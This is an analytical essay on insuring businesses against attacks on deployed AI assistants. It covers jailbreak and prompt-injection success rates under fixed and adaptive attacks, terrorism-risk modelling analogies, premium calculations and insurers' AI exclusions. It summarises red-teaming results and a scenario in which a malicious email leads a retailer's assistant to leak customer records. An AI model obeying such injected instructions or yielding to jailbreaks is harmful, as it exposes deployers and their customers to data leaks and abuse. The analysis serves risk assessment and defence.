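Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks tuned to each one. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Against two of the prompt injection defences, the fixed attacks in a standard test succeeded as little as 1% of the time,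 while a tuned automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who collectively succeeded in every scenario, including those where the fixed attack had failed.

The choice of test can change the retailer's expected loss almost a hundredfold. If the retailer faces 20 leakage attempts a year and each leak costs $185,000 on average, its expected annual loss is $37,000 at a 1% success rate (0.2 leaks) and about $3.5 million at a 95% rate (19 leaks).

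Neither figure is likely to be right. Nasr and colleagues used a large computing budget because they were studying whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Many real attackers may try a known prompt and give up when it fails. If one attempt in 20 comes from an attacker who adapts and succeeds 95% of the time, and the other attempts succeed 1% of the time, the retailer should expect 1.14 leaks a year, costing about $211,000. Attackers who adapt would account for 83% of that loss. The share of attempts that come from these attackers therefore matters as much as their success rate, and testing the defence can't measure that share.

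Human judgement makes a large difference even when attackers don't adapt to a particular model. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 combinations chosen by experts.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
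| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The two zeros show that some developers can stop widely available attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack to the model's replies, so their results don't measure how the same models would fare against an adaptive adversary.

### The effort needed to break leading models

The cost of an attack can change quickly, because suppliers improve their safeguards and attackers improve their tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than seven hours in the later one, about 40 times as long. If an expert's time is worth $200 an hour, the cost rose from about $33 to more than $1,400, which would stop anyone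 who expected to gain less than $1,400.

However, the increase is weak evidence about the retailer's risk, because biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Abusive text in the retailer's name is in the ten-minute group. An insurer also cannot assume that the most capable model is the safest, because the institute found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

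Only the person who discovers a jailbreak has to pay for the expert time. If 1,000 people share a jailbreak that took $1,400 of work, the cost averages $1.40 each, so making jailbreaks much harder to find may deter few of the people who use them.

Automation can also make attacks cheaper to discover. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Timm and colleagues put the cost of finding one by random search at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An insurer writing a one-year policy therefore has to allow for attacks becoming much harder or much cheaper during that year.

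### How insurers modelled terrorism

Insurers have priced attacks by adaptive adversaries before. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them more than $30 billion. *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models* (Mitchell and Silke, 2023) reports that nobody had modelled the concentration of insured value in central Manhattan. Catastrophe modelling firms built terrorism models within about a year of the attacks.

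Terrorism modellers knew that their hurricane methods would not be enough. Insurance Journal (2002) reported that a Guy Carpenter paper from early 2002 proposed using game theory, the study of decisions that depend on what others will do. The paper contrasted storms, which "will not change course after you build a seawall", with terrorists, who change targets. Gordon Woo, who designed the terrorism model of the firm RMS, said the usual probabilistic approach was "simply not up to the challenge", according to CFO.

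AIR, the firm Clark had founded, asked people with experience at the FBI, the CIA and the US defence and energy departments how often attacks would happen and where (Insurance Journal, *New AIR Estimation Model Helps Insurers Price Terrorism Risk*, 2003). RMS also consulted officials but built its model around game theory (Insurance Journal, 2002).

Woo (2013), in *Testimony on Terrorism Insurance Risk Modeling*, explained the reasoning behind terrorism risk models to a committee of the US Congress. Terrorists try to cause the greatest possible loss but follow the path of least resistance, so better security at one site makes an attack on a less protected one more likely. Modellers can use this reasoning to work out the relative risk of different targets. Woo estimated how many attacks succeed from the chance that the security services discover a plot. RMS put that chance at 26% for a plot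 with one member, 60% for three and 95% for ten. These figures follow if each member has a 74% chance of not exposing the plot, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%. The attacks most likely to ruin an insurer usually need many people, and are therefore the least likely to go undetected. Woo concluded that terrorism cover is essentially insurance against the failure of counter-terrorism.

Woo worked for a company that sold such models, and there were few attacks to check them against. By Woo's count, only three major plotters had escaped detection in the United States between 2001 and the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013. Mitchell and Silke found that the three models in common use had changed little since their launch. Two of them omit shootings and trucks driven into people because small attacks rarely cause catastrophic property damage. Attackers have nevertheless moved to these methods, which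 have been common in the West in recent years.

### The dispute over attack probabilities

In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the use of probabilities to analyse terrorism risk. They calculated risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times its consequences, much as an insurer multiplies attempts, success rate and severity, and considered the result a useful first indicator. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, and that terrorism does not differ fundamentally from earthquakes or engineering failures in this respect.

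Brown and Cox replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that attackers act on what they themselves know, which may include the analyst's estimates. Suppose analysts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker sees the ranking. An attacker who expects the top two to be well defended and the bottom two to fail will choose the third, making the ranking wrong. A less confident attacker may choose whichever attack the analysts rank as most likely to succeed, in which case the ranking proves correct because the attacker followed it.

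Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker chooses between two ports. An attack would have a 30% chance of success at port A and a 60% chance at port B, and a successful attack on either would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, reducing the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or both lightly, reducing them to 200,000. If the attacker knows only these probabilities, they will attack B, so the defender should protect B heavily. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work, and switches to A when it would not, protecting only B leaves 180,000 expected deaths, compared with 144,000 if the defender protects both ports.

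Records of past attacks can mislead as well. Brown and Cox give invented figures for two kinds of attack.

| Share of attempts that succeeded | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers | 46% of 1,100 | 11% of 1,011 |
| Skilled attackers | 50% of 1,000 | 91% of 11 |
| Ordinary attackers | 5% of 100 | 10% of 1,000 |

Each group of attackers succeeded about twice as often with attack B as with attack A. A appears four times as likely to succeed as B only because the skilled attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who sees only the first row will strengthen the defence against A and push the skilled attackers towards B, where they succeed more often.

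Ezell and colleagues suggested that intelligence analysts could consider what terrorists know when estimating probabilities. In a rejoinder, Brown and Cox said this could be "worse than useless" when attackers know things that the analysts do not. They recommended listing the probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, then choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across that list.

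These objections matter more for placing defences than for pricing a large group of policyholders. In the ports example, the attacker's research raises the chance of a successful attack on either port from 60% to 72%. An insurer that covered both ports and ignored the research would underestimate its expected claims by a sixth. If it covered only port A, it would expect no attack there, although the chance of a successful one is 12%.

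### Estimating what the attacker will decide

Game theory usually looks for an equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its plan alone. Standard models assume each side knows the other's aims and options, which is rarely true of a deployer and an anonymous attacker. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009), David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks proposed that the defender should instead model the attacker's decision and assign probabilities to the parts the defender does not know.

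In the attacker's-choice model, lowering the success rate can also reduce the number of attempts. Suppose an insurer thinks that a success is equally likely to be worth $50, $500 or $5,000 to an attacker, and that an attempt is equally likely to cost $0.10, $2 or $20. That makes nine equally likely combinations. At a 10% success rate, the expected gain exceeds the cost in eight of them, so the insurer puts the chance of an attempt at 89%. At a 1% success rate, this is true of only six, and the chance is 67%. The expected number of successes per potential attacker therefore falls from 0.089 to 0.0067, a factor of 13. With a fixed number of attempts, it would have fallen by a factor of 10.

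This partly answers Brown and Cox, who say that analysts can and should model what attackers may learn. The insurer can include an attacker who tests the defence first, or one who attacks a neighbour instead. But it still has to guess the gains and costs, and the example allows each attacker only one attempt. If the insurer leaves out attackers who try ten times as often, the calculation will give a wrong answer that looks reliable.

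### What carries over to attacks on AI systems

Research by attackers is a bigger problem for AI systems than for terrorism. Terrorists can seldom rehearse an attack on the real target, but anyone can send the retailer's assistant a trial message, read the reply and try again. Attackers could also use the public leaderboard of FAR.AI's results to choose the model that is easiest to break. The model's developer could use the same results to fix it, so publishing the ranking might make the attacks forecast from it more or less likely.

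Woo's limit on large terrorist attacks, that accomplices might reveal the plan, does not apply to attacks on AI systems. One person with software can attack thousands of deployers alone, and may live in a country where the police will not act. After an attack succeeds, deployers depend mainly on the supplier to prevent it from being repeated. But attackers who want money are in one way easier to model than terrorists, because they are likely to weigh gains against costs roughly as the simple model assumes.

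The lack of data is a much weaker objection when successful attacks are frequent. A rate estimated from three events in more than eleven years has a standard error of 58%, compared with 5% for a supplier that records 400 successful attacks a year. Changes in the rate are also easier to notice. If a supplier normally records ten successes a month and they are independent, a month with 20 or more would happen by chance only about once in 24 years.

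More data can also correct the mistake in Brown and Cox's table. Logs record how many attempts an account made and whether the attempts changed after each failure, so an analyst can often count persistent attackers separately from casual ones. But skilled attackers may spread their attempts over many accounts, and unnoticed successes are not counted. Data on frequent small leaks also give little information about the rate of very large ones. The approach Ezell and colleagues defended is therefore more convincing for common attacks on AI systems than for terrorism, provided the insurer keeps updating the rates.

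### The ransomware surge of 2020 and 2021

An unexpected rise in the rate of ransomware attacks was costly for cyber insurers. In these attacks, criminals encrypt a company's files and demand payment to unlock them. From late 2019, some groups also stole the files and threatened to publish them, which put pressure on victims who could restore their systems from backups. Groups also rented their software to other criminals, so more people could carry out attacks.

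An insurer's loss ratio is the share of premiums it spends on claims, here including legal defence costs. According to Fitch Ratings, the ratio for standalone cyber policies in the United States averaged about 42% from 2015 to 2019, then rose to about 73% in 2020, roughly 1.7 times the earlier average. An insurer whose running costs took 30% of premiums would have gone from a profit of about 28% of premiums to a loss of about 3%.

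The ratio was still about 65% in 2021, even though US cyber insurance prices more than doubled in the year to the last quarter, according to the broker Marsh. Most policyholders pay a higher price only when they renew, so many of that year's claims were made under policies sold at older prices. Insurers also reduced how much they would pay for ransomware and required stronger security, such as a second step when logging in. By 2022 the ratio was back near its earlier level.

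Loss ratios do not isolate the attack rate, because ransom demands and recovery costs rose at the same time. But years of claims from thousands of policyholders did not protect insurers when attackers changed their behaviour. The surge also shows that insurers can survive such a change if they can raise prices and alter terms within a year or two. AI insurers have far less claims experience, and a larger change in the attack rate could leave them much less time to respond.

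### Pricing a rate that may change

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that actuarial models will always lag behind AI. It reports that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, and that new uses and vulnerabilities appear on a similar timescale. At that pace, task length would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. Attack rates won't necessarily follow the same trend, but a rate measured at the start of the policy may be well out of date by the end.

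Shorter policy terms let an insurer correct its price sooner. Suppose losses rise without warning to 1.74 times their old level, as in the ransomware figures. The insurer notices after three months and raises the price of each policy at renewal, with renewals spread evenly over time.

| Policy length | Average time at the old price after the rise | Shortfall, as a share of a year's expected losses |
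|---|---|---|
| One year | 9 months | 56% |
| Three months | 4.5 months | 28% |
| One month | 3.5 months | 22% |

Moving from yearly to quarterly policies halves the shortfall, but shortening them further helps little, because the insurer still needs three months to notice the change. Short policies also leave the deployer with more of the risk. A retailer can lose its cover when it most needs it if the insurer triples the price or refuses to renew after a new attack appears.

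Repeated testing can reveal a change before it shows up in claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers encourage or require regular evaluations and red teaming, and FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as developers release new models. If important changes happen at random times, twice a year on average, a test result has a 14% chance of still being current after a year, compared with 61% after three months. Testing after every change of model or tools would be better still. But repeating the same list of attacks mostly shows whether the developer has blocked those attacks, so testers have to adapt their attacks too, which costs more and makes results harder to compare.

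An insurer can also ask for success rates at several levels of attacker effort. The figures below are invented.

| Attacker's budget | Attackers a year | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| $100 | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| $1,000 | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| $10,000 | 1 | 40% | 0.4 |

The total is 1.5 successes a year. If a new tool makes attacks ten times cheaper, an attacker with $10 can do what used to cost $100, and so on down the table. The total then rises to more than 14 without any change in the number of attackers or their budgets. This calculation requires a separate success rate for each budget. Testers can estimate those rates, but the number of attackers has to come from incident records.

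When insurers cannot estimate even a rough attack rate, they can use scenarios without probabilities. Mitchell and Silke describe this option in terrorism models, where the user chooses an attack and a location and the model calculates the loss to the insurer's policyholders. For AI, the insurer might assume that a jailbreak works for two weeks at every deployer that uses one supplier's model, and limit its cover so that it could pay all the resulting claims. This protects the insurer without an estimate of the attack rate, but only if somebody has thought of the right scenario. To set a premium for the scenario, the insurer still has to estimate its probability.

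## From a loss curve to a premium

To set a premium, an insurer adds its running costs and a risk load to the expected annual loss. The risk load pays for capital and for uncertainty, including the chance of a ruinous year. For AI attacks, the risk load can be several times the expected loss, and it depends mostly on the part of the loss curve that insurers know least about.

### Two ways to set the risk load

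One standard method makes the load a multiple, k, of the standard deviation of the year's total loss S:

premium before expenses = E[S] + k × SD[S]

The other method starts from capital. To survive a 1-in-250 year, an insurer needs enough money to pay the 1-in-250 loss. Premiums supply the expected loss and investors supply the rest. Because the investors could lose their money, they want a yearly return, r, on top of what a safe investment would pay:

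premium before expenses = E[S] + r × (PML − E[S])

The table applies both methods to the thousand deployers that each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. It uses k = 0.25 and r = 8%, and all amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Expected loss | Standard deviation | 1-in-250 loss | Premium, k = 0.25 | Premium, r = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent losses | 10.0 | 3.1 | 19 | 10.8 | 10.7 |
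| Shared flaw, 0.5% a year | 10.0 | 35.4 | 502 | 18.8 | 49.4 |
| Shared flaw, 0.3% a year | 10.0 | 27.5 | 19 | 16.9 | 10.7 |

If losses are independent, investors supply $9 million of capital and want a return of $0.7 million a year. With a 0.5% chance of a shared flaw, they supply $492 million and want $39.4 million a year. Each deployer would then pay $49,400 a year for cover that pays out $10,000 a year on average.

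If the chance of the flaw is 0.3%, the capital method gives $10.7 million again, because the 1-in-250 loss excludes the flaw. The insurer would hold $19 million against an event that costs $500 million. Using tail value at risk instead of the PML brings the premiums much closer together, at $30.0 million for the 0.5% flaw and $22.3 million for the 0.3% flaw.

The premium must also cover expenses. If sales, administration and claims handling take 30% of it, the insurer divides these figures by 0.7. The price per deployer is $15,300 with independent losses and $70,500 with the 0.5% flaw.

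An insurer with other business may need less capital. Hurricanes and AI failures rarely happen in the same year, so the same money can cover both. If a large reinsurer needed only a fifth of the $492 million, its premium before expenses would be $17.9 million instead of $49.4 million. But insurers also own shares. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that AI-related companies produced roughly three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, the main US share index, since ChatGPT's launch. A failure bad enough to shake confidence in AI could therefore reduce the value of an insurer's investments just as the claims arrive.

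### The price of one cover layer

Most policies pay only a slice of each loss. Suppose a cover layer starts at an amount a and pays up to h above it. Each dollar between a and a + h gets paid only if the loss exceeds that amount, so the expected payment is the sum of those chances:

expected payment per event = ∫ P(X > x) dx, with x running from a to a + h

The expected annual payment is the expected payment per event multiplied by λ, the number of events a year. The retailer from the earlier examples has 0.385 leaks a year at an average cost of $185,000. It wants cover for losses between $1 million and $5 million.

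| Cost of a leak | Expected annual loss | Expected annual payment, $1 million to $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle, maximum $500,000 | $71,000 | $0 |
| Pareto, index 3 | $71,000 | $350 |
| Pareto, index 2 | $71,000 | $2,600 |
| Pareto, index 1.5 | $71,000 | $6,500 |

The price of this cover depends on the tail of the severity distribution, where the retailer has no data of its own. The expected annual loss is the same in every row, so it doesn't help set the price.

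The risk load also depends on what else the insurer covers. With an index of 1.5, the yearly payment on this layer has a standard deviation of about $127,000, so a load with k = 0.25 would add about $32,000 to the premium if this were the insurer's only policy. An insurer with 1,000 such policies and independent losses would need to add only about $1,000 to each premium.

How a policy defines one event can matter more than any of this. Suppose the malicious email that extracts records on forty days costs the retailer $200,000 each time. If the policy treats these as forty events, each falls below $1 million and the insurer pays nothing, but if it treats them as one event costing $8 million, the insurer pays the full $4 million. Policies contain aggregation clauses to settle this, but courts have found them hard to apply. As *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes, billions of dollars depended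 on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. The paper suggests that AI policies should name the unifying factor, for example by stating whether similar errors from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

### Leaving out the shared flaw

An insurer can lower the premium by refusing to cover losses from the shared flaw. In the 0.5% case, this reduces the expected loss to $7.5 million and the 1-in-250 loss to $16 million, so the premium before expenses falls from $49.4 million to $8.2 million.

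With the exclusion, each deployer saves about $41,000 a year and takes on an expected loss of $2,500. A company that could survive a $1 million loss would do well to accept the exclusion, but one that could not would lose the cover it most needs. The exclusion does not make the flaw less likely, and in the year it occurs, 500 deployers lose a total of $500 million.

For now, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends this kind of exclusion for failures that start with the supplier of the underlying model, but it acknowledges that the exclusion is easier to write than to enforce. A claims adjuster would have to work out whether the model or the deployer's set-up caused the loss, perhaps by running the same prompts through the bare model and checking the deployer's instructions and search tools. This is often impossible without detailed logs.

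Liability for prompt injection is especially hard to assign, because a court could reasonably blame either the supplier or the deployer. The attack works because the supplier's model follows instructions in text that it should only read, and because the deployer gave the model access to records and a way to send them out.

### A formula with six factors

For the insurer that does offer cover, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a schematic pricing formula:

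premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation / (1 − profit margin)

The expected loss comes from the first three factors: the cost of an incident, its chance per unit of use, and the amount of use. The system factor adjusts for the AI system's design and safeguards, and the sector factor adjusts for industries, such as finance, where mistakes cost more. The accumulation factor accounts for the chance that many policyholders claim at once. The lead author's employer sells AI insurance and makes cover conditional on regular testing, so it has a commercial interest in this approach.

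For the retailer, $185,000 per leak, a 1-in-52 chance per attempt and 20 attempts a year give the earlier expected loss of $71,000 a year. With invented factors of 0.9 for the system, 1.0 for the sector and 1.2 for accumulation, and a 10% profit margin, the premium is about $85,000. Small errors compound because the formula multiplies its factors. If all six factors are 10% too low, the premium is 47% too low.

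Scores from performance evaluations, which run the system under normal operating conditions, supply the probability, and scores from red teaming supply the upper end of the severity. This division suits ordinary mistakes, such as invented refund policies, better than attacks. For an attack, the probability has to be the success rate under hostile conditions, and the exposure has to be the number of attempts. The paper would measure exposure by the volume of requests or text that a system handles, much as car insurers track miles driven. Under that measure, doubling the retailer's honest traffic would double its premium, even if it faced no more attackers than before.

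Testing does help an insurer distinguish safer deployers from riskier ones, which industry averages cannot do. Suppose half of the deployers have a 0.5% chance of a $1 million loss and the other half have a 1.5% chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge everyone for an expected loss of $10,000. The safer half may find this too expensive and leave, which raises the expected loss of those who remain to $15,000. This problem is called adverse selection. A test that separates the two groups allows the insurer to keep both by charging them different premiums.

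The same test can lead an insurer to count a safeguard twice. Testers normally attack the system with its defences switched on, so the measured probability already reflects them. The retailer's 1-in-52 chance is low only because redaction is in place. If the underwriter also applies a 25% discount for redaction, the expected-loss part of the premium falls to about $53,000 while the expected loss stays at $71,000. An insurer can also count the sector twice by applying a sector factor to a severity figure that comes from companies in the same industry.

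It is safer to use the system factor for things the test did not capture, such as whether the deployer keeps usable logs or controls changes to its software. The factor could also cover features that are simple to check, such as whether the agent follows the "rule of two". This rule allows an agent to do at most two of three things: read untrusted material, see private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. The retailer's assistant breaks the rule because it reads strangers' emails, searches customer records and issues refunds.

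The accumulation factor is the weakest part of the formula. In the thousand-deployer example it would have to be about 4.9 with a 0.5% flaw at r = 8%, but 1.07 if losses were independent, so no single value is right for both cases. A multiplier also makes the charge for accumulation rise and fall with expected loss, even when the shared risk hasn't changed. Suppose better filters halve every deployer's separate losses but do nothing about the shared flaw. The expected loss falls from $10 million to $6.25 million, and a multiplier of 4.9 cuts the premium to $30.9 million. But the insurer still needs almost as much capital as before, and the capital method gives a premium of $45.8 million. An insurer would do better to add a separate charge for accumulation, based on the suppliers each policyholder shares with the others.

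*Underwriting the Agent Economy* acknowledges that accumulation risk is the most uncertain and the one actuarial methods help with least. It considers the risk currently low or manageable through exclusions, but expects that to change quickly.

### Choosing defences and pricing insurance

A deployer can use the same estimates to choose between defences, which requires much less accuracy than setting a premium. If the retailer underestimates the number of attacks tenfold, it underestimates the savings from access control and redaction by the same factor, so access control still ranks first. The error matters only when the retailer decides whether a defence is worth its cost. An insurer that made the same error would charge a tenth of the expected loss.

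The two uses can also give different rankings. Suppose two guard classifiers miss the same share of attacks, but one protects half of all deployers and few use the other. They are equally good for the retailer, but the popular one is worse for its insurer because an attack that beats it produces hundreds of claims. A return-on-control figure from one company's tests cannot account for the claims from other companies.

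Insurance changes what a defence is worth to the company that buys it. In the earlier example of an assistant that checks its own actions, adding a set of fixed rules to one model judge saved $92,900 a year. Suppose the rules cost $50,000 and the retailer has full insurance for $120,000. The insurer now receives most of the saving. The retailer has no financial reason to buy the rules unless the insurer lowers the premium by more than $50,000.

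Existing discounts would be too small. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, cyber insurers offer up to 25% for excellent security, which here would be $30,000. Nuclear insurers have long varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections, which would be $48,000. A deductible, which makes the retailer pay the first part of each loss, would give it another reason to buy.

The paper presents cyber insurers' results as evidence that careful underwriting reduces claims. Among the 20 largest US groups, the gap in loss ratio between the best and worst quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware surged. But sorting insurers by their results guarantees a gap, and a bad year would widen it even if luck explained most of the difference. A German survey is more persuasive. It found that insured companies' cyber losses rose by around 70% over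 four years, compared with 250% across the economy, though companies that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with.

### What insurers sell and exclude

Several insurers now name AI failures in their policies. The table draws on *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

| Insurer | What the policy covers | Limit or condition |
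|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model performing worse than agreed | Both sides set the measure in advance |
| Armilla | Underperformance, invented or inaccurate output, regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million; certification with quarterly tests |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | Aimed at middle-sized and large companies |
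| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Not for users of outside services such as ChatGPT |

AXA XL's condition would rule out the retailer if it rents its model from a supplier, as most deployers do. The retailer could not recover much from the supplier either. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard terms, which cap OpenAI's liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A retailer that pays $60,000 a year and loses $1 million would get back at most $60,000.

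Many deployers rely instead on older policies that do not mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover. A leak would normally fall under the retailer's cyber policy. But *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* notes that cover for a prompt injection may depend on whether it counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System", and the retailer's attacker only sent an email. Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, report that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their wording, partly because it is unclear whether an autonomous AI system fits the usual definition of an attacker.

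Other insurers are removing AI from their general policies. Verisk, which writes standard forms used by much of the US industry, introduced an exclusion for general liability policies that took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to claims "arising out of" generative AI. A company would usually rely on its general liability policy for a defamation claim, so the exclusion could leave the retailer to pay when a jailbroken assistant writes abuse about a named person. W. R. Berkley's exclusion is broader and bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a defendant could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff alleges that AI was used.

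More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, which also cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Verisk said in July that it was drafting another exclusion for AI agents. An insurer that files for an exclusion may not use it. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to use it.

CSIS also reproduces a chart of 14 AI risks against eight types of business insurance, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. The chart overstates the gap in coverage because it counts combinations that no company would expect to be covered, such as a patent dispute under an employment policy. The other 22 combinations average between one and two policies per risk, but they are unevenly spread. Fathom, which sponsored the study, promotes the use of independent bodies to verify AI systems,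 one of the remedies the study recommends.

Insurers are cautious for reasons other than accumulation, too. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, applied a standard list of insurability criteria to generative AI. The main problems were the maximum possible loss, the average loss, and the insurer's difficulty in checking what its customer is doing. In their survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies, more than 90% saw a need for AI cover and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. Interest was higher among companies that had already had serious AI incidents, which is consistent with adverse selection.

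The broker Gallagher Re puts most weight on how hard it is to evaluate AI models independently. Its head of cyber security, Ed Pocock, said, "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) also reports his view that without such evaluation, insurers would charge for uncertainty instead of risk. The usual benchmarks help little because they measure what a model can do, not how it fails, and developers may have trained their models on the test questions.

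That uncertainty can add $144,000 to the retailer's premium. After 50 leakage tests in which no attack succeeded, the central estimate of its expected annual loss was $71,000 and the cautious estimate was $215,000. An insurer that charges for the cautious estimate adds the difference for lack of evidence. After 500 such tests, the cautious estimate, calculated the same way, would be about $22,000. The retailer would gain by letting an outside tester run the additional 450 tests, provided that the tester adapts the attacks to the retailer's defences.

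Pocock's statement is too strong if taken literally, because insurers priced car cover for decades from past claims without testing each car. It does apply to AI, because insurers have no claims history to use instead. Evaluation alone is not enough, since it doesn't show how many attackers there are or how much a leak would cost.

For the largest AI developers, the obstacle is how much cover insurers can provide. OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover by October 2025. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of 26 October 2026 that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole industry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also expressed doubt about insurers' expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*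 (2026).

Companies list even remote dangers in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so a warning there is not evidence that the incident is likely. The shortage of cover is easier to confirm, because insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

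### When insurers do not trust the curve

An insurer can use fixed scenarios, as terrorism modellers do, to limit its losses without estimating probabilities. If it can afford to lose $100 million to a flaw that hits half of the deployers using one model, it can cover 200 of those deployers for $1 million each, or 1,000 of them for $200,000 each. It still needs a probability to set the premium.

Low limits are the most common choice, as they were when cyber insurance began, and they let insurers gather claims data at a bearable cost. But low limits do not make cover cheaper per dollar when the risk comes from a shared flaw. Cutting the limit from $1 million to $200,000 in the thousand-deployer example reduces the price per deployer from $49,400 to $9,900, which is still about 4.9% of the limit. Each deployer also keeps the other $800,000 of any loss. Jia and colleagues describe policies some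 insurers are trying that pay a preset sum when a defined failure occurs, which avoids disputes over the size of a loss. These policies suit outages, which are easy to verify, better than leaks, because the cost of a leak varies so much.

A mutual is an insurer that its policyholders own. Suppose the thousand deployers form one and each pay $50,000 a year. After ordinary claims of $7.5 million, the fund would grow by $42.5 million a year, and after about 12 years it could cover the $500 million loss from the shared flaw. There is a 94% chance that the flaw will not strike before then, and the members, not outside investors, would own the money that built up. But if it struck in the first year, the members would have to pay most of the $500 million themselves, or nearly $500,000 each, when half of them had each just lost $1 million.

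*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a mutual insurer owned by the developers of the most advanced models, similar to the one US nuclear operators own. Members would have the expertise to inspect one another and a reason to do it, since one company's disaster would damage them all. But with so few members, the mutual could do little to pool risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives, which are insurers owned by a single company and so don't pool risk between companies.

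Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors deposit the full amount in advance, receive interest, and lose their deposit if a defined catastrophe happens, so the policyholder need not worry that the insurer will fail. At 8 percentage points above the safe rate, a $500 million bond costs $40 million a year, while the expected loss is $2.5 million if the flaw has a 0.5% annual chance of wiping out the deposit. Such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because storms do not follow the stock market, which may not be true of AI failures. Investors also know far less about the models than the developers do, which limits the value of the catastrophe estimates that some researchers hope to infer from bond prices.

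Governments have backed private insurers for nuclear accidents and terrorism. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government backs both. The case for a similar arrangement for AI rests on what happened after 11 September 2001, when insurers withdrew terrorism cover and projects stalled because their bank loans required that cover. A government that commits in advance can also ask for security standards or a share of the premiums in return.

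The main objection to a backstop is moral hazard, which means that companies take less care when someone else will pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites evidence of this in the US terrorism scheme, calls that scheme a straight subsidy, and prefers the nuclear model because the industry pays first. But nuclear operators run about a hundred reactors in known places under one regulator, while AI models are part of countless business systems. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars, expect worries about insuring AI to prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market is forming. CSIS answers that if they are right, a backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing, but this ignores the risks companies might take because the backstop exists.

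A backstop also needs a clear trigger. The drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over a $1.4 billion claim for damage from the 2017 NotPetya malware, because the insurers argued that the attack was an act of war. If attackers exploited a shared flaw at thousands of companies over several months, someone would have to decide whether that was one catastrophe or thousands of ordinary claims.
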